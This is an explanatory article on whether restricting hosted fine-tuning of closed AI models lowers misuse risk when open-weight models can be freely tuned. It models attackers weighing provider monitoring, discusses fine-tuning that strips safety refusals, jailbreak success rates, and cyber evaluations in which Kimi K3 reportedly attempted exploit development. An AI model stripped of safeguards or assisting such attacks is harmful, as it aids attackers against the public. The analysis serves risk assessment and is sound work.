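# Does restricting the fine-tuning of closed AI models reduce risk when open-weight models can be freely tuned?

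## What is the choice, and who can tune which models today?

Some people argue that an AI company does not improve safety by refusing to let customers retrain its closed models, because anyone can download a strong open-weight model and retrain that instead. Others reply that the two kinds of model differ in what they can do and in who can monitor or stop their use.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through the developer's servers or a partner's, as with OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on new data or new rewards, to change what it does. Several companies sell fine-tuning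 of closed models as a hosted service, in which the customer supplies the data and the provider trains the model on its own machines without releasing the weights. The two camps disagree about whether to restrict this service, partly because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months and people differ on how much that gap matters.

### What tuning does to a model

Take a plumbing supplier that wants a model to answer customers' emails in the house style and with the right part number.

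For supervised fine-tuning, the supplier collects old emails and the replies its best staff wrote. Training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to answer each email roughly as the staff did. This doesn't take much data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. It says a job may take several minutes or hours.

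In reinforcement fine-tuning, the supplier writes a grader instead of providing staff replies. The grader is a small program that scores the model's output, for example giving 1 if the part number matches the catalogue and 0 if it doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform generates several replies to each email, runs the grader on all of them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. It repeats this across the emails until the data runs out or the supplier stops the job. OpenAI offered this only for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

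Reinforcement tuning works only on tasks that the base model already gets right some of the time. If the model never succeeds, the grader has nothing to reward, and OpenAI warns customers that they can't train up from a success rate of 0%. A customer who starts with a weaker base model can therefore use the method on fewer tasks.

Either method can leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's weights are large grids of numbers. Suppose one grid, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin grids, *B* (4,096 rows by 8 columns) and *A* (8 rows by 4,096 columns), and the tuned model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The thin grids hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as *W*. So the plumbing supplier's tuned model amounts to the base model plus a small file. A provider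 can keep one copy of the base model and swap in a different add-on for each customer. People who tune downloaded models also use LoRA to save memory, often in a variant (QLoRA) that compresses the original weights.

### What each side holds

Under hosted tuning, the supplier holds its examples, its grader and the tuned model's name, while OpenAI keeps the tuned weights. The name is an identifier starting with "ft:", which OpenAI returns when the job finishes and the supplier includes in its later requests. OpenAI's launch post, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), promised customers that their tuned models "remain entirely under your control". That is fair as a description of their business data, but it overstates their control over the model, which OpenAI can switch off. In the developers' forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked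 whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired that model, and another confirmed that the tuned version is retired along with its base model.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model holds the base weights, the add-on, the training data, and any logs they choose to keep. The developer can't see what they train and can't recall the file. It can still enforce its licence, but only against people it can identify.

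The same split determines which safeguards are possible. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights, and further tuning can weaken or remove them on either kind of model. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account controls that run around a model, and they require someone to control access to it. A hosted model can have both, but a downloaded model has only the safeguards in its weights unless the user adds filters, which an attacker won't do.

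OpenAI put safeguards at several points in its tuning service. It opened reinforcement tuning of its o4-mini model to "verified organizations", according to the forum announcement *Fine-tuning updates*. Training files for that method had to pass an automated screening before tuning could start. OpenAI said in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on tuned versions of GPT-4o and monitored their use. A person tuning a downloaded model at home faces none of these checks.

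Testers often deliberately switch off a model's system-level safeguards. OpenAI does this in its content-safety evaluations of GPT-5.5 Instant to check that the model's own behaviour is acceptable without help from filters. Government evaluators do it to measure full capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute disabled these safeguards on American closed models when comparing their hacking ability with that of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The public versions of the closed models run with the safeguards on, so anyone who uses scores from such tests to argue about hosted tuning also needs to explain how an attacker would get past the filters. An attacker using Kimi K3 would have little need to do so, because the agencies found that its safeguards did not keep it from attempting exploit development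 or offensive cyber operations during the evaluation, and people who run the weights themselves face no provider's filter.

### The market in December 2026

OpenAI used to run the best-known hosted fine-tuning service. It opened GPT-3.5 to tuning in August 2023 and later said that thousands of companies had tuned hundreds of thousands of models, according to The Decoder. It added GPT-4o in August 2024 and o4-mini, the service's first reasoning model, in 2025.

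OpenAI is now closing it. OpenAI lists three steps:

- On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- On 2 July it shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which for most customers will be soon. OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the result for about eight days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. o4-mini has presumably been retired, since a developer in the forum thread noted in the spring that it had a shutoff date in 2026, and it no longer appears among OpenAI's upcoming retirements.

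By the time of the closure, developers in that thread counted only the GPT-4.1 variants as available for supervised tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement tuning. All of these models date from April 2025. OpenAI never offered tuning of GPT-5 or any later model on its self-serve platform. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 as a private beta, with "dozens of customers" helping to refine it before a wider release. That wider release did not come on OpenAI's own platform, and OpenAI retires the original GPT-5 from its standard service on 11 December 2026.

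OpenAI's ordinary customers were never able to fine-tune any model from GPT-5 onwards. In 2026 they lost the ability to fine-tune models that were already a year old. The closure therefore can't show what happens when a company stops customers from fine-tuning its best model, which is how people tend to picture it.

OpenAI gave practical reasons, not safety, for closing self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," OpenAI wrote, adding that it was seeing fewer uses that needed tuning. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for steering models without retraining them and so has an interest in his wider account of tuning's decline,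 but the quoted email is still the best evidence of OpenAI's stated motive. In the thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another developer blamed a shortage of computing power.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless "safety or compliance concerns" call for a faster retirement. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without explaining why. The shorter notice is weak evidence of a safety motive, and it concerns the base models, which customers also use without fine-tuning.

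Other providers still offer fine-tuning, and the most important is Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's own models and lets customers tune them through Foundry, its platform for building with AI models. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, said that current customers could keep training those two models on Foundry and nowhere else. The employee also mentioned Microsoft's earlier commitment to keep tuned models running after their base models retire, which OpenAI does not offer as standard. In the spring, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* still listed GPT-5 as a private preview. By the end of May, Microsoft (2026) had moved it to "gated GA", meaning general availability with limits on who can use it, and with contractual service guarantees. A company that OpenAI turned away in May could therefore ask Microsoft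 for access to tune a stronger model than OpenAI had ever let it tune.

Sawers reports that Google and Amazon still offered managed tuning to enterprise customers in May 2026, Google for Gemini through Vertex AI and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. He doesn't name the versions, which matters because we could learn little about the risk of tuning a current Claude from a service that tunes only an old, small one.

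| Service | What customers can tune | Who gets in | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | General release (May 2026) | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Current customers (February 2026) | davevoutila |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, by reinforcement tuning | Gated release (May 2026) | Microsoft |
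| Microsoft Foundry | Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-20b, Ministral-3B | Public preview (May 2026) | Microsoft |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini, versions not named | Enterprise customers (May 2026) | Sawers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude, versions not named | Enterprise customers (May 2026) | Sawers |

The four models in Microsoft's public preview, which it labels open-source, come from Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. A customer who tunes one of them in Foundry is again subject to a provider's oversight, with an account and a bill. People accept this for the convenience. Microsoft cites the property firm CoStar, which tuned Ministral-3B to run the search on Homes.com because a small model is fast and cheap at high volume.

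### The open-weight models

Those four are small compared with the open-weight models people usually have in mind when they call a restriction pointless. One of them, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Others are DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Microsoft's customers could run from May 2026 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, and the GLM series. The American and British agencies considered GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, and GLM-5.3 has since been released.

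Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence. According to TechInformed's summary, anyone may use, modify and distribute the model, but businesses above a certain threshold that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above set numbers of users or levels of revenue must carry its branding. Neither condition applies to internal use, meaning use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its abilities available to third parties. These conditions therefore don't restrict a person who tunes Kimi K3 privately and keeps the results to themselves, and the licence wouldn't deter someone planning a crime.

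Hardware is a more serious obstacle than the licence. At 4 bits per parameter, a common compressed format, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory takes 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. LoRA doesn't reduce this requirement, because it trains a small add-on but still needs the full base model. By the same arithmetic, gpt-oss-20b needs about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. So anyone may tune an open-weight model, and in practice anyone can tune a small one, but tuning the largest requires renting or owning a rack of expensive machines and knowing how to run a training job across them. A well-funded group can do that, but a lone attacker shut out of a hosted service may have to settle for a much smaller model than the top-ranked open-weight one.

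## How is the added risk worked out when an attacker can choose between models?

An attacker who can't get hosted tuning may still do the same harm with a downloaded model, or without AI at all. Adding up the harm people do with a hosted service therefore overstates the risk the service creates. The relevant measure for a restriction is the service's marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the service minus the expected harm without it. "Marginal" here means additional rather than small, so a marginal risk can be very large.

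### Six steps for judging open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing how much misuse open models add beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already allow. Much later work builds on this framework.

Kapoor and colleagues were partly responding to a 2023 study in which MIT researchers reported that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens able to cause a pandemic. They replied that the same information was on the public internet, so the result alone couldn't show that releasing a model had made anyone more dangerous. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI calls the MIT study "a cautionary tale" for this reason.

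Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six steps from threat modelling, the method computer-security teams use to plan for attacks. The right-hand column below shows how each step changes when applied to a hosted tuning service.

| Step | Judging an open model | Judging hosted tuning of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what resources they have | Also establish whether they could tune and run a large open model alone |
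| 2. Existing risk | Estimate the harm that occurs without open models | Estimate the harm that occurs without the service, including harm from open models |
| 3. Existing defences | List what already stands in the way, such as spam filters and laws | List the same defences, most of which work whichever model the attacker uses |
| 4. Marginal risk | Find evidence of what the open model adds | Find evidence of what a tuned closed model adds beyond a tuned open one, after monitoring |
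| 5. New defences | Ask how society could adapt, including by using open models | Also ask what the provider could do, such as screening training data or suspending users |
| 6. Uncertainty | State the assumptions | Also state how quickly open models may catch up |

Kapoor and colleagues examined two harms. The first was automated searching for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and judged the marginal risk low.

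They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, judging the marginal risk considerable and the defences poor. Users could tune open image models to depict a particular person, and a non-expert could then use the tuned model much more easily than Photoshop. Victims had already come forward. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analysis.

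Their conclusion about software flaws describes the models of early 2024. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. The six steps are still usable, but anyone applying them to hacking now needs up-to-date evidence.

### Turning the framework round

Kapoor and colleagues allowed for the reversed use, writing that an analyst may measure against baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. Their example compares an open release with access through a provider's servers. They warned against assuming that the closed option is safe, since its safeguards also fail. A policy brief from Stanford HAI concludes that selling fine-tuning access brings a closed model's risks closer to those of an open model.

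Applying the marginal risk framework to hosted fine-tuning, rather than to open models, puts open models in the baseline. A stronger open model then lowers the marginal risk instead of raising it, because attackers have a better alternative to the hosted service, even though total risk has gone up. So if an analyst finds that hosted tuning adds almost no risk, the reason may be that attackers are already well equipped.

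A developer who releases weights has to estimate the risk correctly beforehand because, as Hadley notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A company that sells fine-tuning can start with an uncertain estimate and revise it, as long as it monitors how customers use the service.

Neither version is enough to decide whether to restrict a service. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework has no way to weigh benefits against added risk, and that it covers only kinds of misuse people have already thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, calls the marginal-risk approach "complex in practice" and adds that small increases can accumulate into a large one. A provider that finds a small added risk might reasonably restrict the service anyway if hardly any customers benefit from it.

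### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple model makes the comparison in step 4 easier to follow. Take an attacker with a particular harmful task in mind, and let:

- s_o be the chance that they succeed with a tuned open model
- s_c be the chance that they succeed with a tuned closed model if nobody interferes
- d be the chance that the provider stops them before they do the harm

The provider can stop an attacker at any stage, so d covers refused accounts and rejected training files as well as later suspensions. It would also cover newer methods such as the one in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), where an AI agent inspects the training data and the tuned model and rates how harmful the fine-tuning job looks.

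All the numbers below are invented because real ones are hard to get. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open models compared with closed ones as still unclear. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

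Suppose first that a stop is final. Perhaps the police arrest the attacker, or the attacker runs out of money or nerve. They succeed through the hosted service only if the provider misses them and the attack then works, which has probability s_c(1 − d). If they know the odds, they choose the hosted service only when

s_c(1 − d) > s_o

An informed attacker chooses the closed model only if s_c(1 − d) is greater than s_o, where s_c and s_o are the chances of success with the closed and open models if nobody intervenes, and d is the chance that the provider stops the attacker. Otherwise they use the open model and the service adds no risk. Suppose s_o = 0.10 and s_c = 0.15. The two routes are equally good when 1 − d = 0.10/0.15, so the break-even value of d is one third. If the provider stops more than one attacker in three, the closed model is the worse choice, even though it is 50% more likely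 to succeed when the provider doesn't intervene. At d = 0.5, for example, the closed model succeeds 7.5% of the time and the open model 10%. The provider would need better monitoring if the gap between the models were larger. With s_c at 0.30, it would have to stop two attackers in three to reach the break-even point.

Now suppose that an attacker whom the provider stops simply downloads an open model and carries on. Their overall chance of success is (1 − d)s_c + d·s_o. Without the hosted service it would have been s_o. Subtracting gives the added risk:

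(1 − d)(s_c − s_o)

With the same numbers and d = 0.5, the added risk is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5 extra successes per 100 attackers. The same monitoring removed the added risk when a stop was final, but now only halves it. As long as the closed model is better, the added risk falls to zero only if the provider catches every attacker.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose the provider stops half the attackers who try its service, and half of those carry on with an open model. Out of 100 attackers, 7.5 succeed on the hosted service and 2.5 succeed later with an open model, for a total of 10, the same as if the service didn't exist. At this detection rate (d = 0.5), the service therefore adds risk only if more than half of the attackers it stops are able and willing to continue. To work out its marginal risk, a provider needs to know what people do after it suspends them,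 as well as its detection rate.

Attackers can also misjudge d. Someone who believes that the provider catches one attacker in ten expects a 13.5% chance of success on the hosted service and chooses it over the open model. If the provider actually catches half, and those caught cannot switch to the open model, that person's chance is 7.5%. A hundred attackers with this false belief would succeed 2.5 fewer times on average than if the company had never offered tuning. Withholding the service would increase the harm from these attackers, because they would use the open model, which nobody monitors. If those caught can switch to the open model, their mistake does not lower their chance of success.

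*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) contains a more detailed model of the same kind. It takes as one input the total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for a given number of requests, and it estimates a yearly risk of harm. As in the simple model, the uplift from an AI assistant is the difference between two risks. The extra detail helps when the answer isn't obvious. It is unnecessary when getting past the safeguards takes longer than the assistant would save, because experts can see without equations that an attacker gains little.

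### Which alternative to compare with

The simple model uses a tuned open model as the baseline. Analysts have also used the internet. A third option is the closed model without fine-tuning, which an attacker may be able to jailbreak by writing prompts that get around its refusals.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the quality of the monitoring. Suppose s_c = 0.15, d = 0.5, and attackers fall back on the baseline. If the baseline is web search alone, with a 2% chance of success, hosted tuning adds 6.5 successes per 100 attackers. If it is the open model, at 10%, hosted tuning adds 2.5. If it is a jailbreak of the untuned closed model, at 12% after accounting for monitoring of that model, hosted tuning adds 1.5.

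An attacker will tend to use the best route they have, so the baseline should be the best of the three for that attacker. In 2026, an analyst who compares hosted tuning only with the internet is assuming that the attacker doesn't know about open models or can't use them. That is true of some people, and the analyst should say which.

OpenAI had to choose baselines before it released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. It tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as its testers could make it, a practice called malicious fine-tuning (Wallace and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The tuned model fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, but may have added slightly to what people could do in biology with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would cause limited new harm.

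The comparison with other open models is more informative than the one with o3. Anyone could download the open models used as baselines, which were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI controlled access to o3, so attackers couldn't freely use all its capabilities, and an open model weaker than o3 could still have been the best one available to them. Similarly, testers assessing hosted tuning will exaggerate the gap between closed and open models if they tune only the closed one, because an attacker can tune both.

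The jailbreaking baseline most weakens the case for restricting tuning, because if attackers can already get what they want from the ordinary service, removing the tuning service achieves little. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

The figure in the update appears to measure success within ten attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The full report of February 2026 plots results for that kind of test. The figure doesn't mean that half of all attackers can do without tuning, because getting a model to obey a planted instruction once is easier than getting its help through weeks of work on a weapon. Every failed attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice the account. When tuning removes refusals,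 it removes them for every later request, whereas a jailbreaker may have to keep finding prompts that work.

A provider that catches an attacker tuning may also ban them from its ordinary service. In the example above, the attacker who could have reached 12% by jailbreaking would then have to fall back on the open model at 10%, assuming they can't open another account. Trying the tuning service first would give them a 12.5% chance of success overall, so the service would add only 0.5 successes per 100 attackers.

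### Can the attacker really use the open model?

The calculation so far assumes that every attacker knows about both routes and can use either. Zhang argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated when they test for misuse, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time. For the choice between hosted and open tuning, these attributes mostly affect s_o.

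s_o varies partly because of the hardware that large open models need. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the chips alone at $200,000 or more for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model much smaller than Kimi K3. Renting the chips is often more practical, but a hosted tuning service supplies both the machines and the engineering.

A lone attacker who can run only a small open model might have s_o = 0.04 instead of 0.10. If s_c = 0.15 and d = 0.5, the hosted service is then the better choice even when a stop is final, and it adds 3.5 successes per 100 such attackers. It adds 5.5 if they can fall back on the small model after being stopped. With the same monitoring, the service adds nothing when the attacker can run a large open model and a stop is final. The claim that "attackers will just use open models" is therefore much stronger for a well-funded group than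 for an individual.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who never change a model's weights to groups with resources like a developer's. They expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among the well-resourced. But they also point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model once and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download. The framework is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in how people judge open releases, though the point about sharing stripped models goes against that interest.

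A model already stripped of its refusals saves the ordinary user from removing them, but it doesn't supply the hardware to run a very large model or do the tuning for a particular task. The user could rent a machine or use a hosting company, but would lose some secrecy. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies specialising in hosting models know which ones their customers run. The simple risk model assumes that an attacker using an open model is never stopped. That is right for someone using their own machines, but it overstates the chance of success for an attacker who depends on a host.

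The skill barrier may not last either. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the engineering expertise needed for tuning "a fragile barrier" because AI agents can increasingly do that work. If so, s_o rises for unskilled attackers even if no one releases a better open model.

There is less evidence on whether attackers know their options. Solaiman and colleagues report that people have consulted popular chat interfaces in connection with terrorist attacks, though a careful attacker would presumably have avoided a service that can keep records. This suggests that some attackers choose what is familiar and either don't think about monitoring or underestimate it. But these people were using ordinary chat products, and someone who prepares a training file and pays for a tuning job is likely to know more about the alternatives.

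### Why the answer depends on the harm

A provider can't work out a single added risk for its whole tuning service, because s_o, s_c and d all depend on what the attacker wants to do.

Open models can already make fake sexual images, and Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many of these models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. A hosted service for tuning image models would therefore add little to what abusers can do at home. Kapoor and colleagues did find that open models themselves had added considerable risk of this harm.

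Phishing emails are hard for any provider to catch. A message that persuades someone to click a link looks much like marketing, and the attacker can add the malicious link afterwards, so d may be close to zero. But if an open model writes the email equally well, s_c equals s_o and the added risk is zero whatever d is.

Searching for software flaws is also hard to police, because a company checking its own code and a criminal checking someone else's may send the same requests. But the best closed models may be well ahead of open-weight models at this task, and if so, weak monitoring adds significant risk. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A tuning service that failed to stop attackers would shorten that time. The service could also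 help defenders, which is why the calculation includes step 5.

Biological weapons show why counting successes isn't enough. Expected harm also depends on the number of attackers and the damage each success does. Suppose that tuning a closed model raises an attacker's chance of causing an epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and that the provider stops 90% of attackers, who then use an open model instead. The tuning service adds one success per 10,000 attackers, or 10 expected deaths per attacker if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. By comparison, 2.5 extra successes per 100 fraudsters, at $10,000 each, come to $250 per fraudster. These numbers are invented too, and the biological ones may be too high for attackers whose main obstacle is laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues suspected that access to information might not be the main barrier to such attacks.

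A closed model can add little risk where open models are already very good at a task. If a tuned open model gives the attacker a 95% chance of success, even a perfect closed model with no monitoring adds at most 5 successes per 100 attempts. Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to open releases, arguing that a model adds minimal risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

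The service that OpenAI is closing, which lets customers tune GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, may be an example. If an open-weight model from 2026 does the attacker's task at least as well, then s_c − s_o is zero or negative for anyone able to run that model, and ending the service protects no one from them. An attacker with a single gaming card can run only a much smaller open-weight model, and could still lose a useful tool when the service closes.

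## How far behind are open-weight models, and at what?

Researchers usually compare closed and open-weight models as released, without further tuning. They mostly report the capability gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current level.

### Counting the months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached its score and the day its weights were released. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

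By 3 December the lag between the same two models had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model coming out. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a stronger open-weight model arrives, so two people can correctly give quite different figures for the same model on different dates.

The same lag can also mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models were improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A four-month lag is nearly 5 points at the faster rate and 2 points at the slower one.

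The difference can be much larger on a single task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture on which scores rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, with open-weight models about 7 months behind. If scores rose steadily, that lag amounts to about 36 percentage points. On a school mathematics test where every recent model scores above 95%, the same lag might make no difference to scores. The risk depends on whether a model can do what an attacker needs, so the difference in capability matters more than the number of months.

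### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of 3 months since January 2023, or about 7 ECI points. For January to May 2026, it put the average at 4 months and 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months, comparing them gives only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

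The 4-month figure also depends on a rule that is generous to open-weight models. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch resampled its data many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

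When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag rose to 6 months. A 6-month lag fits a difference of 8 points better than a 4-month lag does, since the best score rises by about 7 points in 6 months and by fewer than 5 in 4 months. Six months is probably the better single figure for the first half of 2026.

Raschka's lags for individual models, counted from the day the weights came out, are mostly shorter. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Attackers can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one, so the relevant lag is Kimi K3.1 Pro's. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that in early November this model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

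Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every year's models should not be measured with the same set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. They say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (long series of steps that a model carries out itself) that have made Anthropic so much money. The lags Raschka gives, 130 days for R1 and 95 for K3, barely reflect that change. A new open-weight model may be as far behind closed models as its predecessor was, yet be the first that is useful to an attacker.

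### Hacking: the two government studies of GLM-5.2

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 need an expert. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task.

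The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to carry out a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) each.

GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks, at every level of difficulty, as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out 4 months earlier. On the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly 7 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time.

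AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months from these comparisons. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results, partly because it has fewer networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for misuse because a human attacker can fix the second problem by taking over the planning.

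CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a similar lag. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the model's hacking ability to be about level with Opus 4.6, again a lag of 4 months. It judged overall ability to be about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of 6 months. The scores behind these judgements, in per cent, differ far more on some tasks than on others:

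| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
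| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

Open-weight and closed models perform almost equally well on mathematics, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 trails the closed Mythos Preview by 36 points on ExploitBench and 38 on PortBench. An attacker who wanted to break into a browser could gain a great deal from using a closed model, although the closed models were tested with their system-level safeguards off.

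### Kimi K3 and the value of a finished attack

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies heavily on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns marks for each stage of an attack, from crashing the browser to running code of the attacker's choice.

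Kimi K3 scored 32% on cyberattack ability, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap was wider for finished attacks. Kimi K3 did not get its own code to run on any of the 41 flaws, while the top models did so on 20 of them on average. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind.

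The result was milder on The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable public closed models had completed it in six or seven of ten.

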